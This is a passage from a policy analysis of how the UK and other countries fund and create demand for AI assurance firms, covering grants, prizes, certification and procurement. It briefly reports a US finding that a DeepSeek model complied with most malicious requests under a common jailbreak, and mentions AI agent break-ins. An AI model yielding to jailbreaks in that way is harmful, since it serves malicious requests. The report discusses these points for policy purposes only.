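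The partnerships and the chip academy together come to £48 million, or about 8% of the sums that EconoTimes counted. The package funds both regional growth and assurance, but its main assurance item has no regional focus, and none of the regional items is mainly about assurance.

Some of the security money could still reach assurance firms in the regions. The National Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies. Firms in Bristol and London could both win a share, and the fund's description does not favour either city.

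### Growth zones and data centres

AI Growth Zones are the government's larger regional programme for AI. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report counted five zones by January 2026 and described them as a source of private investment, jobs and data centres. For the South Wales zone, techUK's *New package puts AI at the heart of “national renewal”* (2025) reports an expected £10 billion of investment and 5,000 jobs over ten years. That is £2 million of investment for each job, because data centres need a lot of expensive equipment but few staff.

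A data centre also does little for nearby assurance firms. A tester in Edinburgh can use computers in Newport remotely, and the companies whose models run there may be anywhere in the world. But each zone gets £5 million to help local authorities with AI adoption and skills, and a council could use some of that to teach businesses how to buy an independent test. It would be worth checking whether any council has done this before counting the zones as support for assurance.

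The Budget added a British Data Centre Covenant, which offers operators priority grid connections if they create jobs, support local communities and protect water supplies. Chapman (2026), in *UK Budget 2026*, explains that the covenant is also meant to keep sensitive data from public services and the armed forces in Britain. This could help sovereign assurance, since testers can work more safely with military data on machines in Britain. That would benefit security, but the testers would not need to live near the machines.

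### What regional subsidies have achieved

Regional subsidies are hard to evaluate because governments give them to places that are already struggling. If employment in a subsidised town falls, the subsidy may have failed or may have prevented a worse fall.

In *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by studying Regional Selective Assistance, a British scheme that paid part of the cost when firms in poorer areas invested in ways that created or protected jobs. European Union rules determined which areas were eligible and what share of an investment a grant could cover. When the rules changed, some areas gained or lost support because the EU had altered the formula. The economists predicted each area's support by applying the new formula to its earlier circumstances, so that recent local booms and slumps did not affect the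 prediction. They then looked at whether employment rose where the formula had become more generous.

Raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points, say from 10% to 20% of an investment's cost, increased manufacturing employment in an area by about 10%. Unemployment also fell, which suggests that the new jobs did not all go to people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. But the whole increase in employment came from small firms. Large firms took the money and did no more than they would have done without it. The subsidies did not make firms more productive.

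This is the best evidence for regional support, and the result for small firms matters because most specialist assurance companies are small. If assurance responded as manufacturing did, however, the same increase in subsidy would add only 25 to 150 jobs to the 250 to 1,500 that the North West might have now. A young industry might respond more strongly, but a subsidy for buildings and machines may do little for firms whose main cost is salaries.

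Policies designed to build clusters have a weaker record. In the late 1990s France began giving grants for joint projects to what it called local productive systems, groups of mostly small firms in the same industry and area. *Public support to clusters* (Martin, Mayer and Mayneris, 2011) compared firms that took part with similar firms that did not, before and after the policy began. Officials had tended to choose firms whose productivity was already in relative decline, and the policy did not reverse the decline. The paper also found no robust effect on employment or exports. The grants were small, so larger ones might have done more, but the choice of declining firms suggests that a wish to help struggling places influenced a policy meant to build on success.

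A Bavarian programme did better, at least for innovation. Falck, Heblich and Kipar (2010), in *Industrial innovation*, examined the High-Tech Offensive, which Bavaria launched in 1999 to strengthen chosen industries and their links with public research. They compared changes in those industries with changes in other Bavarian industries and in the same industries in other German states, to remove the effects of anything common to all of Bavaria or to a whole industry across Germany. Firms in the chosen industries became 4.6 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to innovate, while their spending on research fell by 19.4% on average.

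Firms reported better access to outside knowledge, public research institutes and suitable research staff, so their spending may have fallen because they needed less money to get the same results. A less favourable explanation is that public research replaced some work that they would have paid for themselves. The study measured innovation, so it cannot show whether the programme created jobs.

Bavaria also started with strong companies and research institutes. Together with the French results, this suggests that cluster policy is more likely to work when it connects strong organisations than when it tries to rescue weak ones. For assurance, that favours Bristol, Cheltenham or Manchester over a town with no related firms.

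### A service that people can sell from anywhere

The British subsidy study covered manufacturing, and factories are hard to move. An assurance firm is easier to move because it consists mostly of people with laptops and rented computing power. It could take a grant to open an office in Sunderland but do the work in London, or close the office when the grant ends. A government that wants jobs in Sunderland would have to pay for staff who work there and check that they stay.

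Remote work also lets a bank in London buy a test from a firm in Glasgow as easily as from one across the street, and the Glasgow firm may pay less for offices and staff. Assurance firms therefore need nearby customers less than the traditional account of clusters suggests, but they still need a supply of skilled people as much as before. A regional policy for assurance would do better to focus on universities and training than on subsidising offices.

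Some assurance work has to be done in a particular place. Testing a robot or a self-driving car needs a site where it can move safely, and secret defence work needs approved premises and cleared staff. These jobs are harder to move to London or abroad, so they are better candidates for regional support than audits of recruitment software. Ingham reports that the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests public money in British AI companies, will expand into robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing. If it does, testing sites for those products could reasonably be built near the manufacturers.

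### Whether to spread the money or concentrate it

Suppose the government divided the £11 million it promised for new assurance methods equally among Britain's twelve regions. Each region would get about £920,000, enough to employ eleven testers for a year if each cost £80,000. The same money spent in one city would employ about 137. A city with 137 testers in several firms might have a labour market in which a specialist can change employers without moving house, but a region with eleven cannot.

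Concentrating the money in one city also has drawbacks. If that city is London, the money goes where the industry already is, and the regional argument for spending it no longer applies. If it is Manchester, then Bristol, Belfast and Edinburgh get nothing, and ministers have to defend the choice to those cities' MPs. Officials would have to pick a place as well as a technology, and could be wrong about either.

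A promise to bring benefits to every postcode creates pressure to spread support across the country. This is reasonable for adoption and basic training, because businesses everywhere may need help with AI and that help does not depend on a nearby cluster. But it is a bad way to build a specialist industry with perhaps 13,000 workers nationwide.

The strongest regional option is probably to do more of the state's own testing outside London. AISI could open a second laboratory in Manchester, near the National Cyber Security Centre's new training centre and within reach of the National Cyber Force in Lancashire. A permanent public laboratory is less likely to leave than a subsidised company, and its former staff might start firms nearby, as the cluster theory predicts. But AISI's hundred or so experts learn from working together and have other well-paid offers. If some of them resigned instead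 of moving, Britain would be less able to test frontier models, and the North West would have gained only a few dozen jobs.

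## How governments create buyers and suppliers

A government that wants a larger assurance industry can help suppliers by paying for research, training people or giving away tools. It can also find them customers by buying assurance itself or requiring others to buy it. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed measures of both kinds in July 2024. The table compares their proposals with the situation in early December 2026.

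| Instrument | Proposed in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | £10 million from AISI's budget | AISI grants; an £11 million fund with no known awards |
| Pull mechanisms | £50 million | None known for assurance; £150 million for chips |
| Free resources | Public computing power | Computing power for start-ups; AISI's testing software |
| Professional certification | Not among the recommendations | A consortium is preparing for it |
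| Public procurement | Assurance standards for AI that the state buys | A £180 million scheme, partly open to assurance |
| Mandatory standards | A three-year path | No general duty to test AI |

Ministers have so far done more for suppliers than for customers.

### Grants for new methods

A grant pays for research before anyone knows whether it will work. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted AISI to give seed grants for early ideas that needed more evidence before a company could build a prototype. Such a grant leads to a product that sells only if the researchers find a method, a company turns it into a product, and customers want it.

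Britain had already made such grants under the previous Conservative government, when UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI* announced money for 21 projects, or about £900,000 each. The smaller Fairness Innovation Challenge split just over £500,000 between four teams that developed ways to audit AI for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and universities. It ended in March 2025, and DSIT reported that the teams' solutions were publicly available. That is a good result for research, but it doesn't show that any hospital or employer has paid for one of them.

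The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since spent more on grants than the briefing proposed. It chose 20 projects from over 300 applications for seed grants of up to £200,000, so that programme cost at most £4 million. A second programme, on alignment, gave £27 million to 60 teams in eight countries (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). Alignment counts as assurance technology under the briefing's broad definition. But AISI was funding safety research and chose good teams regardless of country, so the total is a poor measure of support for British firms.

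The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund was supposed to be closer to the market. DSIT announced it in September 2025 to pay for new ways of finding and dealing with the risks of highly capable AI, and promised to open the first round in spring 2026. An entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), describes support for research, pilots and prototypes in the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy. When the OECD updated the entry on 28 July 2026, it listed the fund as active but named no winners. Neither DSIT nor its successors appear to have announced any since.

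DSIT's break-up may explain the silence about the fund, which the Cabinet Office fact sheet on the changes did not mention. There is some continuity, because Kanishka Narayan is still the AI minister, and both the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department published his October speech. But while a delay of several months is a nuisance for a university, a start-up with nine months' cash may close before the money arrives.

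### Measuring what a grant adds

The additionality of a grant depends on what the firm would have done without the money. Nobody can observe that, so evaluators compare funded firms with similar firms that did not get the grant. A grant competition provides such firms because some applicants narrowly miss out. AISI turned down more than 280 applications for its seed grants, and could learn a good deal from what happened to the best of them.

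In this invented example, the innovation fund gives 20 firms £200,000 each, or £4 million in total. Officials also follow the 20 applicants that scored just below the cut-off. All 40 firms report their research spending, including any grant money they spend on it.

| Average research spending | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | £300,000 | £560,000 | +£260,000 |
| Near misses | £290,000 | £410,000 | +£120,000 |

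A minister could truthfully announce that the winners' research spending had risen by £1.30 for every pound of public money. But the near misses also spent more, perhaps because the whole market was growing, and the winners would probably have done the same. The estimated effect of the grant is

£260,000 − £120,000 = £140,000 per firm.

Each pound of grant therefore added 70p of research. The other 30p replaced money the winners would have spent anyway. Across the programme, £4 million of grants bought £2.8 million of extra research.

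With so few firms, this estimate is very uncertain. If the change in spending typically varies between firms by £250,000 (the standard deviation), the standard error of the difference is

£250,000 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ £79,000,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −£15,000 to £295,000. The grant may have had no effect at all, or it may have brought in a lot of private money. If the fund spent its entire £11 million on 55 such grants and followed 55 near misses, the interval would narrow to between £47,000 and £233,000. That would be enough to show that the money did something, but not whether it was well spent.

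The comparison can also mislead because judges prefer strong proposals, so the winners might have grown faster than the others even without the grant. Comparing only firms near the cut-off reduces this problem, and drawing lots between proposals with equal scores would remove it. Testers are also scarce. If a winner hires one from a firm that narrowly missed out, that firm's spending falls and the grant looks more effective than it was. Officials should also ask after three years what the firms have sold, since the extra research is meant to lead to sales.

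The government already applies a cruder test before it pays some grants. The UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, which supports things such as datasets for AI companies, normally covers up to 50% of costs for an applicant that will profit from the result. It can cover up to 70% if, among other conditions, the project would not go ahead at a lower rate. This is the right question, but applicants have a financial reason to say they need the higher rate. Tracking firms that narrowly missed out on a grant would be a better check, and would need little more than a clause in the application form requiring every applicant to report its spending later.

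### Prizes and promises to buy

Under a pull mechanism, such as a prize, a government pays only for success. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed first studying which kind of mechanism suits which technology, and then spending £50 million. One of their suggestions was a £10 million prize for techniques that let a developer prove a fact about a model without revealing the model or its data. For example, an auditor could confirm that the training data contained no sensitive information without seeing the data.

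They supported the idea with NASA's Lunar Lander Challenge, which awarded $2 million and led to about $20 million of investment. A little arithmetic shows why an assurance prize might not do as well. Suppose n teams compete for a prize V, and each has a probability p of winning it. A team that cares only about the prize will spend at most pV, so all the teams together will spend at most

n × p × V.

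Five teams that each have a 15% chance at £10 million have expected winnings of £1.5 million each, or £7.5 million altogether. The government should expect to pay out the same £7.5 million, because there is a 75% chance that somebody wins. The prize by itself therefore cannot attract more research spending than it is expected to cost. NASA's competitors presumably overrated their chances or hoped for further rewards, such as fame or later contracts. An assurance prize would attract much private money only if firms expected to have customers afterwards.

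Setting the test for an AI assurance prize is also harder than it was for NASA. Judges can see whether a rocket has landed in the right place, but they would struggle to define what makes one bias audit better than another, and teams would work towards whatever criteria the judges wrote. Proofs about models are a sensible choice for a first prize because other researchers can try to find flaws in them.

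A lack of cash may be another obstacle. The briefing expected start-ups to be the main competitors because large consultancies prefer steadier work, but start-ups are the firms least able to fund two years of research before they are paid. Milestone payments, which the briefing also suggested, would help, although the state would then pay for some projects that are never finished.

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if a company manages to make it. The government has accepted this principle for AI chips. In June 2026 ministers set aside £150 million to buy novel chips for running AI models, according to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026). The government had a use for the chips, which would go into a £750 million public supercomputer. It would find it harder to specify how many tools for interpreting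 models it wants, or at what price. The same package included £18 million for research on hardware security, which counts as assurance technology under the briefing's definition but will do little for a firm that audits recruitment software.

### Free tools and computing power

AISI gives away Inspect, its testing software. A new firm that builds on it can spend its first months designing tests instead of writing the program that runs them and records the answers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard tool for public bodies, laboratories and assurance firms if the government keeps supporting it. They also expect it to give British firms "a distinct advantage", because those firms could hire people trained on it and work with the team that maintains it.

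Inspect plausibly lowers costs for new firms, but an advantage for British firms is more doubtful, because a start-up in California can download the same free software. British firms would still be closer to AISI's engineers, but those engineers also help foreign users and may move abroad. A good free tool also takes business from any British company that hopes to sell a testing platform. On balance, Inspect probably does more for British buyers and for safety than for British suppliers' revenue.

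Computing power is different, because the state can ration it. The briefing proposed free access to public computers for assurance researchers and companies. *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a similar scheme run by Sovereign AI, the government unit that backs British AI companies. The unit offered start-ups up to a million processor hours each on public supercomputers, and "trust & assurance" was one of six priority areas. At £2 an hour, a full award would be worth £2 million, ten times AISI's largest seed grant. The round has closed. It suited firms that test large models, but firms that mostly read vendors' records don't need a supercomputer.

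Assurance firms have trouble getting access to the systems they are supposed to examine. AISI has piloted secure enclaves with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. These are protected computing environments where an outsider can test a system while its owner keeps control of the confidential parts. If the state made such environments cheap and familiar, vendors would have one less excuse to withhold material.

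### Why DSIT started with people

In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT considered how a customer, such as the hospital buying X-ray software, could tell a good assessor from a bad one. The hospital might check whether the assessor's staff are certified as qualified, whether its testing method is certified to a standard, or whether UKAS has accredited the firm. DSIT decided to begin with certifying staff, mainly because it thought the market too immature for the other two options.

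If methods were certified, customers would know what they were getting, and certificates based on international standards could help British firms sell abroad. But certification can be slow and expensive, as cyber security firms' experience with the Common Criteria scheme suggests. Assurance firms also combine several methods to suit each client, so a certificate for a bias test would not cover the whole job. DSIT was also concerned that experts still disagree about the best methods. A certificate might give the false impression that they agree, and then discourage a firm from changing its method when a better one appears.

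Assurance firms do such varied work that it is hard to write accreditation requirements that fit them all. One firm may test chatbots by attacking them, for example, while another reads governance documents. DSIT thought the most feasible option for now was for an accredited body to certify a firm's management system. Such a certificate would be weak evidence of the quality of the firm's tests.

Certifying individuals looked more achievable. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and the UK Cyber Security Council offered a model, with a common standard of competence and recognised specialisms. Trained people can also adopt new methods without waiting for a revised standard. But DSIT thought it was too early for a regulated profession. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute had found that auditors need to understand a system's effects on society as well as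 its technical compliance, and that there is no clear, accessible route into the job.

The consortium that is supposed to build this profession started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), BCS chairs the consortium and leads on professional standards, while techUK runs a group that represents the companies building, buying and using AI. AISI and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, lead on innovation and measurement. In its first year the consortium has to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills each role needs, and list the information assessors need from their clients. Certification will come later, probably starting with auditors.

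On that timetable, the groundwork will be ready around June 2027. The briefing's three-year path to mandatory standards would have ended at about the same time if ministers had started immediately. The hospital will have to wait longer than that for a certificate it can check.

Certifying testers could also do some harm while they are scarce. A demanding exam will keep out some capable people and raise prices, but customers will learn nothing from an easy one. Even a qualified auditor can do poor work when the client withholds data or the fee is too low, which is why the accountancy profession supervises firms as well as individual accountants. Certification also doesn't create demand for assessors' work.

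### The state as a customer

The state can create clients for assurance firms without a new law by changing what it buys. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted public bodies to require higher safety and security standards for the AI they buy. The British government set a precedent in 2014, when it began requiring Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, for some of its contracts. Such a requirement affects only companies that choose to sell to the state, though it may push small ones out of the bidding.

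Ministers have chosen to buy new technology instead. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* announced a procurement scheme on 31 August 2026 with four challenges, covering the NHS, defence, computing efficiency, and the security and resilience of AI agents. The last challenge, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is clearly open to assurance firms. Sovereign AI asks for an evidence-based, preferably automated way for an organisation's head of security to judge the risks of a particular agent in a particular setting. Bidders may also offer monitoring and controls to reduce those risks. A firm with a good testing product could apply, but one that sells experienced auditors' time would find it harder.

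The terms address several of small firms' complaints about public contracts. According to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026), bidders need no minimum turnover or cash reserves, may get some money in advance, and keep the intellectual property they create. Most contracts should be worth between £1 million and £3 million. The scheme has since grown to £180 million, enough for about 90 contracts of £2 million. Spending a quarter of that on the safety of agents would provide £45 million, four times the size of the assurance innovation fund.

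The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two contracts on 2 December, neither of which went to an assurance firm. Arondite will receive £3.1 million to help the armed forces swap AI models in and out of their systems, and Doubleword will receive £2 million to make AI cheaper to run. *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026) reports that awards for the agent challenge may follow and that a second round opens on 7 December.

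Some public money for testing AI agents also comes from a national security fund. Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026) describes a pilot in which simulated colleagues and adversaries will put agents under pressure before anyone deploys them. The fund's backing suggests that parts of the state already want this kind of product.

The procurement scheme pays only for development and trials, so a firm can complete a successful pilot and then find that no department has a budget for the product. Ministers could reduce this risk by naming a likely buyer at the start and agreeing what result would lead to an order. Sovereign AI prefers solutions to the agent challenge that can spread widely, such as those built on open-source software. This helps the organisations that need protection but leaves the winner with less to sell.

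### Rules that oblige companies to buy

A legal duty to test AI would create more customers than any of these schemes. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted a public three-year plan leading to mandatory standards for risk assessment, safety and security. They also wanted agreements to keep these standards in line with American and European rules. The standards would apply only where the risks were significant, such as in critical national infrastructure. They compared the proposal to emissions standards, which had led companies to invest heavily in climate technology.

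How much of the new demand would reach British assurance firms is another matter. Suppose a law requires an annual test of 2,000 AI systems in power, water and transport, and each test costs £50,000. The total bill is £100 million. If the operators do half of the testing with their own staff, and foreign firms win 30% of the remainder, British third-party firms earn

£100 million × 0.5 × 0.7 = £35 million.

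The operators, and in the end their customers, pay the whole £100 million. The industry's revenue from the rule is part of the rule's cost, not a benefit to the economy. The benefits that justify this cost have to come from preventing accidents and attacks, or from useful AI that people would otherwise have been afraid to install. If a serious failure would cost £2 billion, for example, the tests would have to reduce the chance of one by five percentage points a year to cover their cost. Emissions standards are similar in this respect too, since their main purpose is cleaner air.

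Compulsory testing can conflict with a government's plans for growth. In June 2026, ministers were aiming to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, when about a quarter of British firms used it. Testing delays each installation and costs small companies proportionately more. A £50,000 test would take 5% of the annual revenue of a company that earns £1 million, but a bank would hardly notice it. If the rule deters enough companies from using AI, there will be fewer systems to test, and the assurance industry will lose some of the business the rule was meant to create.

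Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways answered that companies that trust AI will buy more of it, so good standards should increase adoption. A plan published years ahead would also give firms time to adjust, and the certainty might attract them to Britain. They also argued that other countries already had binding rules, citing the EU's AI Act and an American executive order, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, six months after the briefing appeared. The argument about certainty still has merit, but any clear and stable policy can provide certainty, including a firm promise not to legislate. Whether standards raise adoption probably depends on the product. A hospital may well buy more diagnostic software if the law guarantees a proper test, but a shop that wants help with its stock orders is likely to see the test only as an added cost.

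In May 2026 the UK government still favoured regulation "at the point of use" (Westminster Brief), but the summer's incidents moved it a little closer to binding rules. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government will amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control and AI-powered attacks. The changes are meant to cover reporting serious incidents and near misses, reviewing serious incidents, and AI risks in essential services.

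Mandatory incident reporting creates a different kind of demand from compulsory testing, because a company does not have to commission a test before it installs anything. It does have to notice incidents in order to report them, so it will want software that monitors its agents, and perhaps outside experts who can work out what went wrong. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, an American cyber security company, told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would achieve little unless companies could see what their agents were doing in real time. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and would gain from such a rule, but the point is sound, because several agent break-ins had come to light only months later. Baker also warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness".

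### Why companies buy without a rule

The need for a law depends partly on how many companies would buy assurance without one. techUK says investors ask for it when they examine a company, insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and purchasing departments are starting to write AI governance into contracts. All three are credible, but techUK represents the technology industry, including firms that sell assurance, and gives no figures for how often these reasons lead to a purchase.

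Insurance could create voluntary demand for AI testing. If a company pays £200,000 a year to insure against AI failures and a test costs £30,000, the test pays for itself once the insurer offers a discount of more than 15%. The insurer will offer that discount only if it believes that tested systems fail less often. To know that, it needs records of claims, which are short for a new technology.

Survey evidence is indirect, and more of it concerns obstacles than motives. Companies in the Common Criteria survey that avoided certification because of its cost would presumably resent a compulsory certificate. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's finding on legal uncertainty supports making rules clearer, but does not show that companies want more rules. The Ministry of Defence's directive creates demand for evidence, but not necessarily for outside firms to supply it.

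None of these sources includes a broad survey of why buyers paid for their last AI audit. The government could add that question to its next market study. If most buyers said an investor or a large customer had insisted on it, a general law would be hard to justify. If most were preparing for European rules, the voluntary market would be weaker than it looks.

### Starting with critical infrastructure

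Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed a more limited approach in November 2026, for the critical infrastructure that they think needs sovereign assurance. AISI would help define the requirements, and UKAS would then accredit the firms that met them. Public bodies could choose suppliers from the resulting list, and the firms could use their accreditation to win private customers.

DSIT had rejected accreditation as a first step because it could not find requirements that suited every kind of assurance. Limiting the scheme to one demanding use partly answers that objection, because it is easier to specify what a tester of AI in a power station must know than what all AI testers must know. The October spending package gave AISI money to develop technical standards, so part of the work may already be funded.

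Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the plan would take AISI beyond its remit as a security research body and would need a political decision. They also warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, and give research funding as an example of what to avoid, though AISI already runs two grant programmes. Writing requirements for power and water companies would take its experts away from frontier models, at least for a time. AISI might also be tempted to build the requirements around Inspect, which would favour firms that use it and shut out better methods.

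If only three firms are approved, they can charge high prices, and operators may wait months for a test. AISI could avoid some of this by publishing the requirements early and letting firms qualify for one kind of system at a time.

Demand is the larger gap. Many power and water companies in Britain are private, so the government cannot make them use the list by changing its own purchasing. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could make them use it, because it covers essential services and ministers already intend to amend it to reduce AI risks there. Requiring those services to have their most dangerous AI systems tested by an accredited firm would be close to the limited mandatory standard that Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had in mind, and would not affect most businesses. It would create a modest number of customers, probably far fewer than the market forecasts assume, but in services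 where a failure would do the most damage and the cost of testing is easiest to justify.

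## Rival national programmes and access to foreign markets

A British law on critical infrastructure would create customers only in Britain. To earn anything like the larger forecasts, British assurance firms would also have to sell abroad, where other governments are helping their own firms. Some foreign customers could not use a British certificate even if the test behind it were excellent.

### Singapore sells trust

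Teo (2026), Singapore's digital minister, said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that the country "will not, and cannot, try to outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI". She said it would compete by being a place where AI is well tested and well governed, in the hope that companies and researchers would choose to work there. For Singapore, assurance is therefore mainly a way to attract other AI business. If the strategy works, most of the gain will go to hospitals, banks and AI developers in Singapore, so the testing firms' revenue will understate it.

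Teo also worried about depending on foreign AI systems that a country cannot fully inspect. British advocates use the same worry to argue for sovereign assurance. Teo proposed more technical expertise inside government and co-operation with like-minded countries.

Singapore's main body is the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for digital industries. IMDA released its AI Verify testing framework in 2022. The government also put S$50 million into a research centre on digital trust, which became the country's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

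In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot to match organisations that used generative AI with firms that could test it. One of its aims was to lay the "foundations for a viable assurance market", according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Each application had to be in use or about to be, the tester had to be external, and the testing had to go beyond a review of procedures. By May the foundation had paired 17 organisations with 16 testers.

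A permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* reports 30 tested applications from 14 sectors and 12 places. Changi General Hospital, for example, had the firm Guardrails AI test a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis and doses. Thirty is a small number, and because the foundation introduced the customers to the testers, it is hard to know how many would have looked for one themselves.

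Singapore has moved faster than Britain on accreditation. Teo announced a scheme for testing firms in May 2026, and IMDA named the first five accredited firms on 14 October (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026). DSIT had put off accreditation because assurance firms do such different work. Singapore avoided this problem by accrediting each firm only for the kinds of test it has shown it can do (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). The scheme covers technical testing of generative AI, so a firm that only reads governance documents cannot apply.

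AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes a free accreditation that lasts 12 months. Assessors look at a firm's finances and track record as well as its tests, and the firm must commit to doing business in Singapore. A foreign tester can therefore qualify, but Singapore gets some of the work. It is too early to know whether accredited firms win more customers.

### Germany and the state of Hesse

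Germany already has well-known testing organisations. The TÜV companies grew out of nineteenth-century associations that inspected steam boilers, and now inspect cars and lifts. VDE, an association of electrical engineers, has put its safety mark on appliances for over a century. A German company that wants its AI tested may well prefer one of these organisations to a British start-up, even if the start-up has better methods.

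Germany's main federal project was MISSION KI, which the national academy of engineering, acatech, ran from May 2023 to December 2025. acatech's *MISSION KI* states a commercial purpose, arguing that "AI made in Germany" could become a competitive advantage if domestic companies could more easily bring good products to market. The digital ministry paid €32 million, according to VDE's *Prüfbare KI-Qualität* (2025), but only part of this went on testing because the project also set up two AI centres.

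The result was a voluntary quality standard and an online test portal, which the partners presented in November 2025. VDE, the TÜV companies' AI laboratory, PwC Germany and a Fraunhofer research institute helped write the standard. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a company first analyses how much protection its use of AI needs, to determine which requirements matter most. It then checks the system against criteria in six areas, including transparency and reliability, and receives a report that it can show to investors or submit with a bid for a public contract.

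The standard is for low-risk systems, which face few requirements under EU law, and companies can follow the procedure themselves. Germany's testing organisations have therefore helped to create a product that many small companies could use instead of hiring a tester. The testing organisations may still gain if a start-up that begins with the portal later needs an outside opinion and hires one of the firms that wrote the criteria.

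Hesse has the closest foreign equivalent to the British regional argument. In February 2023 the state and VDE opened the AI Quality & Testing Hub in Frankfurt to improve the quality of AI and make products more competitive, according to VDE's *Artificial intelligence put to test* (2023). Land Hessen's *Unmittelbare Beteiligungen des Landes Hessen an privatrechtlichen und öffentlich-rechtlichen Unternehmen* (2026) lists the state's half of the company as €12,500 of the €25,000 share capital. The total is the legal minimum for a German limited company and does not indicate what the hub costs to run.

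The hub got a new head in July 2026, whose first task is to sell its recently launched testing framework. VDE's *Joachim Bürkle Is the New Managing Director* (2026) mentions projects with various partners over three years but doesn't give the number of customers or jobs. Hesse's digital minister said that AI quality and compliance were "becoming a real business case" as European rules took effect. About two weeks later, the EU published a delay to the most important of those rules.

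The hub is also regional policy, but Frankfurt is Germany's banking centre and not a struggling town. Hesse is competing for AI companies that might otherwise choose Munich or Berlin, and Germany as a whole gains little if a company merely moves from one state to another.

### Testing sites paid for by the EU

The European Commission and member states have spent more on facilities for testing AI than on companies that do the testing. In 2023 they began funding Testing and Experimentation Facilities for healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities, with a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. Groups of universities, research institutes and companies run them at sites across the EU. A start-up can test a weeding robot in a real field, for example, and small companies usually pay a reduced price.

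The European Commission justifies the test sites by saying that European companies invent AI products but struggle to get them to market. Good test sites may solve that problem without creating many independent assessors. Test results can also help a company show that its product meets the law, but the sites do not issue the certificates that the law requires.

Subsidised test sites in the EU are serious competitors for assurance work that depends on a particular place. A British region that builds a robot testing ground will have to attract customers who could use those sites instead. It will do best with products that have to work in British conditions, such as cars that drive on the left.

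### The United States, South Korea and Canada

The United States justifies its programme on security grounds and says little about jobs for testers. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre is part of NIST, the national standards agency. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024. The centre's work includes testing American models for cyber and biological risks, examining foreign models for weaknesses, and resisting foreign rules that the administration considers a burden on American companies.

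In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre's job also includes promoting American AI, so a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia might want someone else to repeat the test.

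Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Britain's AISI could act as an "honest broker" because neither AI superpower created it. The Chinese government may be less convinced of British testers' independence, because Britain works closely with American intelligence agencies, but that independence could appeal to countries that buy from both the United States and China.

South Korea has linked assurance to public purchasing. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, aims to strengthen national competitiveness as well as protect people's rights. Certification remains voluntary, but public bodies buying AI for sensitive uses must give priority consideration to certified products. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, already certifies the trustworthiness of AI systems. If public buyers come to expect Korean certificates, foreign testers could lose certification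 work even though no law excludes them.

Canada has concentrated on research. It launched a safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and pays for much of the work through its research council and the research organisation CIFAR. The government argues that people will adopt AI if scientists understand its dangers. Canada may produce good testing methods this way, and foreign firms will be able to use many of them.

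### How a test crosses a border

Firms can sell much assurance abroad without official permission, but they may struggle to win customers who have never heard of them. If a bank in Frankfurt wants a second opinion on its chatbot, it can hire a firm in Leeds, and only the bank has to be satisfied with the report.

Accreditation can help assurance firms enter foreign markets, because UKAS, the Singapore Accreditation Council and similar bodies in most trading countries have agreed to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. In February 2025, Singapore began accrediting organisations that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI (Singapore Accreditation Council, *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*). In Britain, UKAS gave its first such accreditation to BSI, the British Standards Institution, that November. BSI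 (2025) announced that it also held accreditation from the Dutch national body. A BSI certificate can therefore give a customer abroad some confidence, but only that a company manages its AI work properly.

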